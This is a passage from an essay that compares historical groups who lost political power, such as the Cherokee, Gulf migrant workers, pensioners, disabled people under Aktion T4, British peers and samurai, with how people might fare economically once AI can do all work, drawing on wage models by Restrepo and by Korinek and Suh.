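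Georgia wanted Cherokee land, especially after prospectors found gold there. The state declared Cherokee law void and barred Cherokee people from testifying against white people in its courts. In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, which authorised the president to exchange tribal land in the East for land west of the Mississippi. Georgia then sentenced a missionary, Samuel Worcester, to four years' hard labour for living among the Cherokee without a state licence. The Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832) that the state's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia kept applying its laws there, and President Andrew Jackson did nothing to protect the Cherokee.

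That same year Georgia gave the land away to its citizens by lottery, in lots of 160 acres, or 40 acres where people thought there was gold. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee, without their government's authority, signed a treaty that surrendered the nation's remaining eastern land, about seven million acres, for $5 million. Most of the nation protested, but the Senate ratified the treaty by a single vote. Soldiers began to round up the Cherokee in 1838. About 16,000 people went west, and a common estimate is that 4,000 of them died in the camps or on the journey.

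The Cherokee had very little leverage because settlers in Georgia wanted their land and wanted them gone from it. Planters, by contrast, needed their slaves alive and working. Treaties, lawyers and supporters in Congress could help the Cherokee delay the settlers, but the Cherokee provided nothing that the settlers would miss after removing them.

Decades later the federal government broke up much of the land that tribes still held. The Dawes Act of 1887 allowed it to divide reservations into private plots, usually 160 acres for the head of a family, and to sell the rest to settlers. The government held each plot in trust for 25 years, after which the owner could sell it or lose it for unpaid taxes. A 1906 amendment let officials end the trust early for owners they considered competent. Congress at first exempted the Cherokee, but in the 1890s it imposed the same division on their land and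 abolished their courts.

By the usual federal figures, tribal land shrank from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended the policy. Roughly 60 million of the lost acres were so-called surplus land, and another 27 million or so were private plots that their owners lost. Individual title was the form of ownership that American courts protected best, but it did not save the land of owners who had little money, credit or influence over the officials in charge.

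### Was removal a costly mistake?

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive uses Indian Removal to argue that even very unequal groups often lose by taking each other's property. Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy was to persuade tribes to replace hunting with modern farming, so that they would need much less land and the United States could acquire the rest without harming them. Guive thinks this was working well with the Cherokee. He blames Andrew Jackson's change of policy on racist ideology and on the government's inability to keep white intruders off Cherokee land. He argues that the change made it harder for other tribes to take American offers seriously and made the Indian Wars worse.

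From 1835 to 1842, the Seminole in Florida fought a war against their removal. The war cost the United States some $30 million to $40 million, and about 1,500 of its soldiers died, most of them from disease. Congress had set aside $500,000 for the whole removal policy in 1830.

The link between removal and later wars in the West is weaker. Tribes had reasons to distrust American promises well before 1830, and the Shawnee leader Tecumseh had already built an alliance against further loss of land before the War of 1812. Tribes kept signing treaties after removal until Congress ended the practice in 1871, although many had little choice. Gold rushes, railways and the destruction of the buffalo would probably have caused wars on the plains even without removal. Removal may have made them worse, but Guive does not estimate by how much.

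The benefits are also hard to measure. Much of the land the south-eastern tribes lost became part of the most profitable cotton region in the world. Measuring them fully would mean comparing the income from that land with what the United States could have gained under Jefferson's policy, which was also meant to obtain most of the land.

Even if the country lost overall, the people who pressed for removal may have gained. A Georgian who won 160 acres in the lottery paid very little for the land, while taxpayers and soldiers from every state bore the burden of the Seminole war. A taking that harms a nation can therefore still be rational for the people who demand it. The nation's losses won't stop them if they can also outvote or intimidate everyone else.

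There is little sign that removal made settlers' property less secure. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court held that American courts would not recognise land titles that private buyers obtained directly from tribes. A settler's title therefore came from the United States or from a state such as Georgia, and dispossessing the Cherokee removed a rival claim to his land. People kept buying land eagerly, and federal land sales reached about $25 million in 1836, then a record, although that total included land in many other places.

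Some white Americans were alarmed, but mainly about the authority of federal courts and treaties. Late in 1832, South Carolina was claiming the right to nullify federal tariffs, and Jackson's allies did not want Georgia to join it. They pressed Georgia's governor to pardon Worcester and another missionary, and both men went free in January 1833. The Cherokee got nothing from this settlement. In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the Supreme Court found that Congress had never abolished the reservation of the neighbouring Muscogee (Creek) Nation, and state courts soon applied the same reasoning to the Cherokee. But these rulings concerned criminal jurisdiction and did not affect private land titles.

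Guive may therefore be right that removal was costly, but his wider argument requires the cost to come from settlers losing confidence that their own property was secure, and it did not. He also notes that rational expropriation has often involved groups that did not share a legal system. His clearest example is Tasmania, where colonists killed many of the inhabitants and sent the survivors to a penal settlement, and where he thinks there were no authorities to negotiate with. The Cherokee, however, lost their land even though they had authorities who negotiated treaties and hired lawyers, and even though the US Supreme Court upheld their position.

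### Migrant workers in the Gulf

The six Arab monarchies of the Gulf are the closest present-day example of a legal order in which most residents lack political power. The following shares come from censuses and official estimates, except Qatar's, which is an outside estimate.

| Country | Year | Residents without citizenship |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 2010 | 89% |
| Qatar | recent years | about 88% |
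| Kuwait | 2023 | 68% |
| Bahrain | 2020 | 53% |
| Saudi Arabia | 2022 | 42% |
| Oman | 2020 | 39% |

Most of these people are workers from South Asia, other Arab countries, South-East Asia and Africa, but not all are poor labourers. The totals also include bankers, doctors and family members.

The law has taken less from these migrant workers than from the other three groups. They own what they earn, they may leave in principle, and many earn several times what they could at home. But they have lacked the freedom to change employers. Under the sponsorship system (*kafala*), a worker's right to stay in the country has depended on a particular employer, who could often block a move to another job. A worker who left the job anyway risked detention and deportation. Some employers have also withheld wages or kept workers' passports, which is illegal but common.

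Property is very secure for people the rulers want to attract. Foreigners have been able to buy freehold homes in parts of Dubai since 2002, and the city's financial district has its own English-language courts, which apply common law and employ judges from abroad. Foreign investors and foreign construction workers are both non-citizens, so how well someone is protected depends on money and visa type as well as citizenship. A fund manager has little reason to think he will end up on a construction worker's contract.

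The workers do nearly all the private-sector work in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, so they could have great leverage if they acted together. But each worker has very little, because recruiters can find a replacement abroad, and most Gulf governments ban or restrict unions and strikes. When thousands of construction workers in Dubai stopped work over pay in 2007, the authorities detained many of them and threatened to deport them. The Gulf monarchies are also rentier states, living largely on oil and gas.

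That kind of wealth may have slowed reform for women too. When Tertilt and colleagues plotted countries' incomes against women's legal rights in 2000, the same six states stood out as rich countries where women had few rights. The researchers suggest that these states grew rich on natural resources without going through the usual process of development.

Conditions for migrant workers have improved most where outsiders applied pressure. After Qatar won the right to host the 2022 football World Cup, journalists and trade unions drew attention to the workers building its stadiums. In 2014 delegates brought a complaint against Qatar at the International Labour Organization, the UN labour agency. Between 2018 and 2021 Qatar abolished exit permits for most workers, let them change jobs without their employer's permission and introduced a minimum wage of 1,000 riyals a month (about $275). Enforcement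 has been uneven. The workers' own governments can also help, though they compete with one another for jobs. The Philippines stopped sending new workers to Kuwait in early 2018 after the murder of a Filipina maid, and within months Kuwait agreed that workers could keep their passports and phones.

### Allies with power of their own

All four groups lived among people who had power, and most improvements came when some of those people took their side. These allies could vote, controlled an army or a government, or could threaten a valuable sporting event. Some acted out of conviction, but many also stood to gain. The Union needed soldiers, fathers wanted to protect their daughters, and Qatar wanted a successful World Cup.

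Help of this kind could end when those giving it no longer needed to. In 1877 the federal government stopped using troops to protect Black voters in the South, and Southern states later disfranchised them. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and 1,342 in 1904. Black Southerners did not get effective federal protection of their right to vote until the 1960s.

Well-meaning allies could also do harm. Many of the Dawes Act's strongest supporters called themselves "friends of the Indian" and believed that private plots would protect families better than tribal ownership. The tribes had no vote on the policy, and they had lost much of their land before they could make these supporters reconsider.

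The Cherokee had allies before their removal, but too few to prevent it. Missionaries went to prison for them, thousands of Northern women signed petitions, and the Removal Act passed the House of Representatives by only a few votes. These allies still made a different result possible. With nobody powerful to appeal to, the Cherokee would have had only the goodwill of the people who wanted their land.

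## Groups without power that the law went on protecting

Pensioners, children and people with severe disabilities produce little that others will pay for, and few could defend their homes or savings by force. Yet most legal systems have let them keep much of what they own, and many also provide for their care. When Hanson compares humans with retirees, he assumes that such protection could survive a far larger gap in ability. Whether it could depends on what protects retirees now.

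### Four explanations

People may protect the old because they expect to be old themselves. In the earlier two-group example, helping a victim was worthwhile if the added risk of being next was above one third. An American man of 20 has roughly a three in four chance of reaching 70. If he values the distant future as much as the present, he should defend old people's property even if he cares only about himself. But this argument gives him no reason to defend children or people born with a disability, because he will never be in either group.

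Family ties could protect both, because relatives who have power may use it for a member who has none. This should keep a child safe if her parents are capable and respected, but it does little for an orphan or a child whose whole family is powerless.

A group may also protect itself by voting. If voting is what protects groups, we would expect old people to do better in democracies than in dictatorships, and children, who can't vote, to do badly everywhere.

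The remaining explanation is the precedent argument, that taking from the weak would endanger everybody else's property. *Political Economy of Redistribution* (Diermeier, Egorov and Sonin, 2017) presents a model in which this fear can protect people who cannot protect themselves alone. Five players start with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 0 units of wealth. Any change to this division needs three votes, and the fifth player can veto it. He would like to take everything from the third and fourth players, which would give him 7 units. The first two players would lose nothing at first by agreeing, but the next round would start from the new division. They refuse because they foresee that the third and fourth players, with nothing left, would have no reason to vote against him, so he could use their votes to take the rest.

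The division becomes stable only when three of the four players without a veto hold equal amounts and the fourth has nothing, for example 3, 3, 3 and 0, with 1 for the player who has the veto. Three players are enough to block him, so they let him rob the fourth, whose support they don't need. Their alliance is fragile, because if one of the three gains a veto, he no longer needs the other two, and they can lose most of what they had. Precedent in this model therefore protects only people whose support the other defenders need.

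| Explanation | Who should be safe | Who should be at risk | Whose power it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expecting to join the group | old people | children, people born with a disability | people of working age |
| Family ties | people with capable relatives | people with no relatives, or powerless ones | relatives |
| Votes | old people in democracies | children, anyone under a dictator | the group, and officials who obey election results |
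| Precedent | people who own what the powerful also own | people who live on benefits or special privileges | other owners |

People who expect to join a group, or who care about a relative in it, can protect it only if they have power themselves. Votes give a group some leverage of its own, but only while officials, police and soldiers carry out the result, and these have always been human. Precedent protects a group only if powerful owners fear for their own property. Those owners have also always been human, although the model doesn't require them to be.

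### Pensioners

Old people have more allies than other dependants. In *Children and the Elderly*, Preston (1984) counted three sources of self-interested support for them: old people vote, working-age people would otherwise have to support their own parents, and they expect to grow old themselves. Children can count only on their parents' concern. Preston remarked that if people lived their lives backwards, adults would insist on much better conditions for children.

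American figures fit his account. In 1970, poverty among the elderly was twice the national rate, but by 1982 it had fallen below the national rate, mainly because Congress had expanded Social Security, the public pension. Over the same period, poverty among children under 14 went from 37% below the rate for the elderly to 56% above it. Federal spending per child on the main children's programmes was 9% of federal spending per old person. This exaggerates the difference because states and towns pay for most schooling, but on a wider count, public spending per old person was still three times the amount per child.

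In 2023, about 15% of American children and 10% of Americans aged 65 or over were poor by the official measure. Under the Census Bureau's supplemental measure, which accounts for non-cash benefits and medical costs, the two groups had roughly equal poverty rates.

Votes might explain the difference. In the 1982 congressional election, 65% of Americans aged 65 to 74 voted, more than double the share among people in their twenties. Congress rejected the large cuts to Social Security that President Reagan proposed in 1981 and 1982. But younger voters wanted broadly similar pension policies, and they had their parents and their own old age to think about, so we can't tell from the American case which explanation is right.

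*Social Security and Democracy* (Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin, 2002) used data from 1960 to 1990 and case studies from southern Europe and South America to compare pension spending in democracies and similar countries without elections. The democracies spent slightly less of their national income on pensions, and their pension budgets grew a little more slowly. If votes were the main protection for pensioners, democracies should have spent more. *Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?*, by the same economists, compared 142 countries over the same years and also did not find the differences in redistribution that voting theories predict.

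These totals don't show who received the money, and a dictator may spend a lot on pensions for retired officers and officials. The results also don't mean that rulers could ignore everyone. In 2018 the Russian government proposed raising the pension age for women from 55 to 63. Protests followed, President Putin's approval ratings fell, and he lowered the proposed age to 60. Russians could not easily vote him out, but he still preferred to have their support. The evidence suggests that pensioners can keep their pensions without competitive elections, but it doesn't show that they could keep them if the government no longer needed the cooperation of working-age people.

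Britain provides a closer test because pensioners with the same record of contributions are treated differently depending on where they live. The state pension rises every year for those in Britain, the European Union, and countries such as the United States whose agreements with Britain cover the increases. For roughly 450,000 pensioners elsewhere, mostly in Australia and Canada, it stays frozen. Losing the vote doesn't seem enough to explain the freeze. Until 2024, Britons lost the vote after fifteen years abroad, but a pensioner in Florida who had lost hers still got her increase because the agreement between Britain and the United States covered her. The freeze also affects a group that few British workers expect to join.

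Going by precedent, a pensioner's savings should be safer than her public pension. Her bank account has the same legal form as her doctor's or her landlord's, but the government can revise her pension without touching anyone's account. Governments change pension rules far more often than they seize bank deposits. They have also taken retirement savings that were kept separate from other property. In 2010 and 2011, Hungary's government took over most of the roughly $14 billion that nearly three million people held in compulsory private pension funds, after telling members that they would otherwise lose future state pension rights. Most of those people could vote, and the governing party won the next election.

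### Children

A child can own land or money, but an adult has to manage it and may be tempted to keep it. Medieval English law guarded against this when a child inherited land under socage, the ordinary free tenure. The guardian was the nearest relative who could not inherit the land, so he gained nothing from the child's death, and he had to account for the profits.

Heirs to land held by military service had less protection. Their guardian was the feudal lord, who kept the income from the land until they came of age and could sell the guardianship. The barons' own children could become wards of the king if their fathers died, so in 1215 the barons made King John promise in Magna Carta that guardians would take only reasonable revenues and would not ruin the estate. Parliament abolished the system in 1660.

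Children sometimes needed protection from their own parents. At common law, a father was entitled to his young children's wages, but not to land they had inherited. The child actor Jackie Coogan earned an estimated $3 million to $4 million in the 1920s and 1930s. When he grew up, he found that his mother and stepfather had spent most of it, and he sued and recovered only $126,000. In 1939 California passed a law that allowed courts to set aside part of a child performer's earnings. Most children whose parents take their money don't have Coogan's fame or the public's sympathy.

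Guardianship gave much less protection to children whose relatives lacked power. After the federal government divided tribal land in eastern Oklahoma, thousands of Native American children owned plots, some with oil beneath them. In 1908 Congress gave county courts authority over these children's property, and the courts often appointed local white businessmen and lawyers as guardians. Many charged enormous fees or leased the land cheaply to their friends. A 1924 investigation for the Indian Rights Association and other groups found that this plunder was widespread. Parents could do little to stop it, because the courts often treated them as unfit to manage property too.

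Adults' concern for children tends to stop at their own. Preston cites an estimate that about a third of American national income passed from earners to people without earnings in the same household. But in a 1983 poll, people aged 50 or over opposed higher taxes for local schools by 62% to 28%, while younger adults were evenly divided. Separation also weakened parents' ties to their own children. In 1978, only 41% of American children who lived with their mother after a marriage ended received support payments from their father.

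### People with severe disabilities

The law has also protected the property of adults who cannot manage it. By the early fourteenth century, English law gave the king custody of the land of people who had lost their reason. He had to support them and their households from the income and return the land if they recovered. He also held the land of people who had lacked understanding from birth. He had to provide them with necessities but could keep the rest of the income. When they died, the land passed to their heirs, who therefore had good reason to resist anyone who wasted it.

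Powerful relatives have won improvements for people with no property to inherit or leave. Rosemary Kennedy had an intellectual disability, and her brother, President John F. Kennedy, signed laws in 1963 that paid for research and community services. In the early 1970s, a Pennsylvania association of parents sued the state for excluding their children from school. The settlement influenced the 1975 federal law that gave disabled children a right to public education. In 1977, disabled people themselves occupied a federal building in San Francisco for more than three weeks until the government issued rules against discrimination.

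Such protection has often been weak. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people in the twentieth century, many of them in institutions, and the Supreme Court upheld the practice in *Buck v. Bell* (1927). Young adults seldom expect to develop a severe intellectual disability, and people living in institutions may have no relative who visits. Nazi Germany killed many people in that position.

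### Aktion T4

In October 1939, Hitler signed a letter authorising certain doctors to kill patients they judged incurable. Historians call the resulting programme Aktion T4, after the address of its Berlin office, Tiergartenstrasse 4. Asylums filled in forms about their patients, and doctors who had never met the patients marked which ones to kill. Staff at six centres gassed them and sent their families false death certificates. By its own count, the programme killed 70,273 people between January 1940 and August 1941.

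The form asked what work each patient could do and who visited regularly. Medical historians later compared the files of patients who died and patients who survived, and found that ability to work was the most important criterion. Jewish patients died regardless of what work they could do. The question about visitors and the false certificates both suggest that the organisers expected trouble from families.

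Some families would not have resisted. In 1920 Ewald Meltzer, director of a Saxon home for disabled children, asked parents whether they would agree to a painless end to their child's life. Meltzer opposed such killing, but 119 of the 162 parents who answered said yes. Saying yes on a questionnaire is different from handing over a child, and these parents had already placed their children in an institution. Still, the survey shows that kinship did not always make people want to protect a disabled relative.

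Many others did object once they suspected the truth. Some families took relatives home, and others demanded explanations from asylums or prosecutors. Lothar Kreyssig, a judge who supervised the guardianship of disabled people in Brandenburg, noticed that many of his wards had died. He forbade asylums to transfer the rest without his consent and reported one of the programme's leaders for murder. The Justice Ministry forced him to retire. Paul Braune, a Protestant pastor, sent the government a memorandum in July 1940, and the Gestapo imprisoned him for about ten weeks. When people living near the Grafeneck centre became restless, the authorities closed it in December 1940 and moved its staff to Hadamar, where the killing resumed.

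The best-known protest came from Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, in a sermon on 3 August 1941. Besides appealing to pity for the patients, he argued that if the state could kill unproductive people, nobody would be safe after growing old, falling ill or coming home disabled from the war. People copied the sermon and passed it around. That month the bishop of Limburg told the justice minister that old people near Hadamar were afraid of going into state hospitals because they thought they would be next. Some Nazi leaders wanted Galen dead, but others feared losing the support of Catholics in his region during the war.

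Hitler ordered a halt to the gassing on 24 August. The protests probably contributed, but historians disagree about how much, because the programme had also reached its planners' 1939 target of about 70,000 deaths. The separate killing of disabled children continued, and at least 5,000 were killed during the war. Asylum staff went on killing adults by starvation and overdose. Staff at three of the centres gassed concentration camp prisoners, and about a hundred T4 staff went to Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka, where they helped murder some 1.7 million Jews. Historians estimate that between 250,000 and 300,000 disabled people were killed across German-held Europe, so most died outside the programme that Hitler stopped.

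Family ties therefore made the killing slower and more secretive, but they did not prevent it. These ties helped most when relatives found out in time and the regime needed the relatives' goodwill. In occupied Poland and the Soviet Union, German units shot or gassed psychiatric patients with much less concern for their families, whose opinion did not matter to the war effort. Public protest in Germany did not extend to the murder of Jewish patients, whose relatives had no power left.

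Galen's warning also shows how the expectation of joining one group can protect another that few people expect to join. It blurred the line between people disabled from birth and people who had become unproductive, a group that a healthy worker could fear joining. That fear subsided once the killing moved into hospital wards and became less visible. Throughout these years, German courts continued to settle ordinary disputes over contracts and wills among people whom the regime did not persecute.

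### British landowners after they lost power

Unlike these dependants, ruling groups begin with power and may use it to secure their future. By a common estimate, about 7,000 people owned four-fifths of the land in the United Kingdom in the 1870s. Members of the same families held many of the highest offices, and hereditary peers sat in the House of Lords by right of birth.

Their political power then declined in stages. In 1911 Parliament replaced the Lords' veto over most legislation with a power to delay it. A 1999 act removed all but 92 hereditary peers. In March 2026, the Lords accepted a bill that abolished the remaining hereditary seats from the end of that parliamentary session, although the government promised some of the departing members seats for life. The change leaves appointment and election as the only ways for aristocrats to sit in Parliament.

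Their wealth held up much better. Bond and Morton (2023), in *A Reconsideration of the Economic Decline of the British Aristocracy 1858-2018*, searched for the estates of 4,014 hereditary peers who had died since 1858 and found values for 3,074. These averaged about £11.9 million in 2018 prices. According to The Conversation's *The British aristocracy*, average wealth fell from more than £20 million early in the twentieth century to around £5 million later. The median, which a few very rich dukes barely affect, was also over £1 million in every decade.

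Many historians date the aristocracy's economic decline to the farming depression of the 1870s, when land prices began to collapse. Bond and Morton found no sign that peers' wealth fell until the years between the world wars, and no reliable link between their wealth and land prices. They infer that many peers had already put money into shares. The drop was sharpest for those who inherited after 1920, when the government doubled the top rate of inheritance tax to 40%.

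Peers' share of Britain's wealth fell along with that of other rich people. The wealthiest 1% of Britons owned about 70% of the country's wealth at the end of the nineteenth century and less than 20% in the early 1980s. In most years, the average peer was still several times as rich as the average member of that 1%.

The records omit wealth in trusts and land under family settlements, so they probably understate what these families controlled. They also exclude peers who left too little to need a probate grant and younger sons without titles, who usually inherited much less. In 2019 the campaigner Guy Shrubsole estimated that the aristocracy and gentry still owned about 30% of England.

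Precedent helps explain why the law went on protecting the earls' property. An earl held his farm under the same kind of title as a brewer or a shopkeeper, and it would have been hard to cancel one owner's title without alarming the others. Parliament took a great deal from the earls, but through taxes that also applied to brewers. The peers were never completely powerless, however. They had votes, money and friends in government, and their children married into the families of bankers and industrialists.

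### The samurai's stipends

Japan's samurai lost their stipends, a form of income that nobody else had. They were hereditary warriors who had governed the country for over 250 years, and by the nineteenth century most lived on stipends from their lords. After the Meiji Restoration of 1868, the new central government took over the payments. *Japanese Credit Supply and Growth* (Basco and Tang, 2017) puts the samurai at 5.4% of the population in 1875, and Samurai Archives, an online reference work, reports that stipends absorbed as much as half of state revenue around 1873. In 1873 the government also began conscripting commoners, so it no longer needed a warrior class.

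Japan's Meiji government first invited samurai to exchange their stipends for cash and bonds, and about a third of those eligible accepted. In 1876 it made the exchange compulsory and issued bonds worth 174 million yen, nearly a third of national income. Some samurai lost as much as three-quarters of their yearly income.

The terms were proportionally more generous to holders of small stipends, but the payouts were still very unequal. By the usual figures, about 500 of the largest holders, mostly former lords, received bonds averaging about 60,000 yen. More than 260,000 lesser samurai received bonds averaging 415 yen, which at 7% interest paid about 29 yen a year, much less than a labourer's wage.

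That same year, the government banned most samurai from wearing swords in public, and several revolts broke out in the autumn. Many scholars regard the loss of stipends as a main cause, according to Samurai Archives. The largest rising followed in 1877, when Saigō Takamori, a former leader of the Restoration, led tens of thousands of men from Satsuma in the south-west. The new conscript army defeated them within eight months. The samurai had trained for war all their lives, but the government could now recruit and arm other men.

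Converting the samurai's stipends into bonds did not frighten other owners away from investing. The government had recently given farmers formal titles to their land. It also let samurai use their bonds as capital for new banks, which grew in number from a handful to about 150 by 1879. Stipends were paid out of taxes, so cutting them saved the treasury money without calling into question anyone's ownership of a farm or shop.

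The new government may have compensated the samurai more because of kinship and politics than because of precedent. Most of its leaders were samurai themselves, and they still needed educated men as officials, policemen and teachers. This let them divide the class by employing some samurai and making the former lords comfortable. The rest had too little support to undo the change.

### Did aristocrats come out well?

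In online arguments about whether owners of capital would keep their position in an AI economy, some people point out that industrialisation ended the dominance of aristocrats, and others reply that the aristocrats' heirs are still rich. The British figures support both claims, because the heirs kept a high standard of living after losing most of their political power and much of their share of national wealth. In the terms used here, this is relative disempowerment.

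But Britain's peers are a poor guide to aristocrats in general. There were only a few hundred of them, chosen from the top of the landed class, and no revolution or occupying army ever took their estates. Nobles made up about 1% of the population in eighteenth-century France and a much larger share in Poland and Spain, where many were already poor. Most of their descendants stopped living as nobles long ago, and nobody has tracked their wealth as thoroughly as the British peers'.

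Landowners usually lost nearly everything when a regime set out to destroy them as a class. In November 1917, the Bolsheviks abolished landlords' ownership of land in Russia without compensation. In 1945, the authorities in the Soviet zone of Germany seized all estates of more than 100 hectares, also without compensation. French nobles who fled the Revolution lost their land too, but they recovered part of its value in 1825, after the monarchy returned and their allies controlled the government. Even Japan's former lords lost their privileged position during the American occupation, when a new constitution abolished the peerage and a one-off tax took up to 90% of the largest fortunes.

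British peers and Russian landlords both had valid legal title to their land. In Britain, power passed largely to people who owned property under the same law and had reason to uphold it. The Bolsheviks intended to abolish private ownership of land, so they did not fear the precedent that seizing estates would set.

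## Whether AI would end people's power as workers and owners

The British peers had estates and shares to live on after they lost their place in government. Most people own far less, and their leverage over the economy comes mainly from doing work that somebody needs. Kulveit and colleagues base the economic half of their argument on this. In the United States, household spending makes up about 70% of national output. In their example, people can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas find it worthwhile to supply it, and people have the money to buy it mainly because they do useful work themselves.

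If AI did all work more cheaply than people, employers would no longer need them, and a strike would cost an employer very little. People's income would then depend on what they owned or what others chose to give them. The argument also claims that owners who contributed nothing else would gradually lose their ownership. Someone could accept the argument about workers and still reject this further claim.

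### Labour scarcity after the Black Death

The Black Death is a rough test of whether people gain leverage when others need their work more. Plague killed perhaps a third to a half of England's population between 1348 and 1350, and landowners had to compete for the surviving workers. The government tried to hold wages at their old level with an ordinance in 1349 and the Statute of Labourers in 1351, but many employers paid more anyway. By the usual estimates, labourers' real wages had roughly doubled by the middle of the fifteenth century. Serfdom, which obliged peasants to work for a lord and stopped them from leaving, had almost disappeared from England by 1500.

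Workers were also scarce in much of Eastern Europe, yet lords there took away peasants' freedom. A Polish law of 1496 let only one peasant a year leave each village, and another in 1520 required at least one day of unpaid work a week. Russia's law code of 1649 removed the time limit for recovering runaway peasants. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that scarcity itself gave lords the motive, because where land is plentiful and peasants can leave, a landowner can't live off their work unless he stops them.

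English lords had the same motive but were less able to act on it, because they undercut one another and a peasant could often find another lord or a town willing to take him in. In Poland, towns were weaker, lords had more control over the courts, and grain exports made forced labour more profitable. The comparison suggests that being needed gives workers leverage only if they can also withhold their work. It is far from a controlled experiment, though, because most of the eastern laws came a century or more after the plague.

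A Polish lord still had to keep his serfs alive and fit to work. If machines farmed his land, he would have no reason to bid for peasants or chase them when they ran away. The medieval evidence doesn't cover that case, because human work was essential everywhere before and after the plague.

### Comparative advantage and its limit

Economists often reply that people would still find work even if AI were better at everything. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, describe a version of this reply in which AI systems are to people as people are to ants. By the principle of comparative advantage, the systems might still trade with people, because doing people's work themselves would take time from something else.

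Suppose an AI system and a person can each write contracts or translate documents.

| | Contracts per hour | Translations per hour |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 20 | 40 |
| Person | 1 | 10 |

The AI system is better than the person at both translating and writing contracts. But the system could write half a contract in the time it needs for one translation, while the person could write only a tenth of a contract in the time she needs for one. If she spends an hour doing 10 translations, she frees a quarter of an hour of the system's time, in which it can write 5 contracts. An employer therefore gains by hiring her.

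Comparative advantage ensures that there is useful work for her to do, but not that she can live on the pay. If the system costs $8 an hour to run, it can produce the 10 translations she does in an hour for $2, so no employer will pay her more than that. If the price of computing falls by 90%, the most she can earn falls to 20 cents an hour.

American horses and mules lost most of their work to engines in this way. Their number fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. A horse could pull a cart as well as ever, but on most farms its work was no longer worth the cost of its feed. People's wages could fall for the same reason, though people may have other ways to support themselves because they can own property and vote.

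The example also leaves out the time it takes to work with a person. Someone has to explain the job to her, wait for the result and check it. If this takes another quarter of an hour of the AI system's time, she saves the employer nothing and won't find a job at any wage. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed this kind of obstacle with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell in June 2026, in a section on why human employees would be hard to integrate into a machine economy.

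Her wage limit might instead be high, because computing has many uses. If an hour of the system's time were worth $800, she could earn up to $200. So whether people could live on their wages depends on the price of computing relative to food, housing and energy.

### Wages when machines can do everything

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out where wages would settle in an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do all valuable work with computers. He assumes that computing power keeps growing and that markets are competitive. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, perhaps including crafts and hospitality, which does not.

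Computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work. One might expect them to specialise in some of it and leave the rest to people. But the computers' part would then grow with computing power while the people's part stayed the same size, and growth would stall until computers did some of the people's part too. People may go on doing bottleneck work alongside the machines, but at a wage set by the machines:

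wage = value of a unit of computing × units of computing needed to replace the worker

People who do supplementary work earn less than this limit. If they earned more, it would pay to replace them.

In the model, the value of a unit of computing settles at a fixed level, so wages stop growing while the economy keeps growing. Suppose replacing every worker would take 100 units of computing and the economy has 100 units. Labour can then receive at most half of all income. When the economy has 9,900 units, labour can receive at most 1%, even if no one's wages have fallen.

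Labour's share of income could take a long time to shrink. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second and that the world's computers together perform about 10^21. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains would have about 80,000 times the computing capacity of those computers. But AI may need much less computing than a brain to do the same job, in which case labour's share would shrink sooner.

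Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce there what they produced before. Since competitive markets put people where they add the most, workers outside such a zone must together earn at least as much as they would inside it. The proof assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. If workers in the zone also needed scarce land or energy, they would have to outbid the AI economy for it.

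*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) reaches a gloomier result. In its model, production requires many tasks of different complexity. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, which rises over time, and only people can do the rest. Automation at first makes people more productive because it frees them to do the remaining tasks. Later, there are too many people for the few tasks left.

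The size of the fall can be calculated from their formula and their simulations' starting values. If nobody invested in more machines, the wage would change as follows.

| Share of tasks automated | Wage, in units of output |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.35 |
| 61% (their starting point) | 1.40 |
| 70% | 1.17 |
| 82% or more | 0.50 |

So wages can reach their lowest level while people still do almost a fifth of the tasks. By then people are so plentiful that an extra worker adds no more than an extra machine.

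Investment can prevent this, because more machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. Wages then depend on how fast investment grows relative to automation. With the same starting values, wages grow by 2% a year if the tasks left to people shrink by 1% a year. They grow fastest when those tasks shrink by 9% a year, but if the rate stays above 18%, wages eventually fall to 0.5. In this version of the model, people always have some tasks left. If there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, machines eventually do them all and wages fall to 0.5 however much people save.

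Korinek and Suh simulated two scenarios, one in which full automation takes 20 years and one in which it takes 5. Wages collapsed before automation was complete in both, after only about three years in the faster one, while output growth eventually reached 18% a year.

The two models disagree less than they appear to. In Korinek and Suh's model, 0.5 is also what a person produces without machines. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with an earlier one that has no computers, which are the only kind of capital in his model. Both models therefore imply that after full automation people could still earn at least as much as they could without machines. But today's workers earn much more than that because they have machines to work with, and after full automation those machines would be just as productive without workers.

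Korinek and Suh extend their model in two ways, with opposite effects on wages. In the first, a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, receives a tenth of income, and wages peak after about ten years even under slow automation. People lose their scarcity value after 25 years, although some tasks remain that only they can do. In the second, AI also speeds up research, and productivity rises so quickly that even the lowest possible wage can keep growing. Korinek and Suh expect both effects to matter but do not model them together, so their results do not settle the long-run level of wages.

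A good wage would not necessarily give workers leverage. Restrepo remarks that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas in an AGI world "we would not be missed". A worker in his model might earn more than she does now, but her employer could replace her with computing at roughly the same cost, so she would have little hope of changing anything by threatening to leave.

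### Work that people might keep

People may keep some jobs because customers or voters want a person to do them. Korinek and Suh call these nostalgic jobs, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers. If there are enough of them, wages can keep rising even after machines could do everything. A government could also keep wages rising by limiting automation. When Korinek and Suh add such limits from year 14 of their 20-year scenario, wages keep growing instead of collapsing, but the economy eventually loses almost all the output it could have had.

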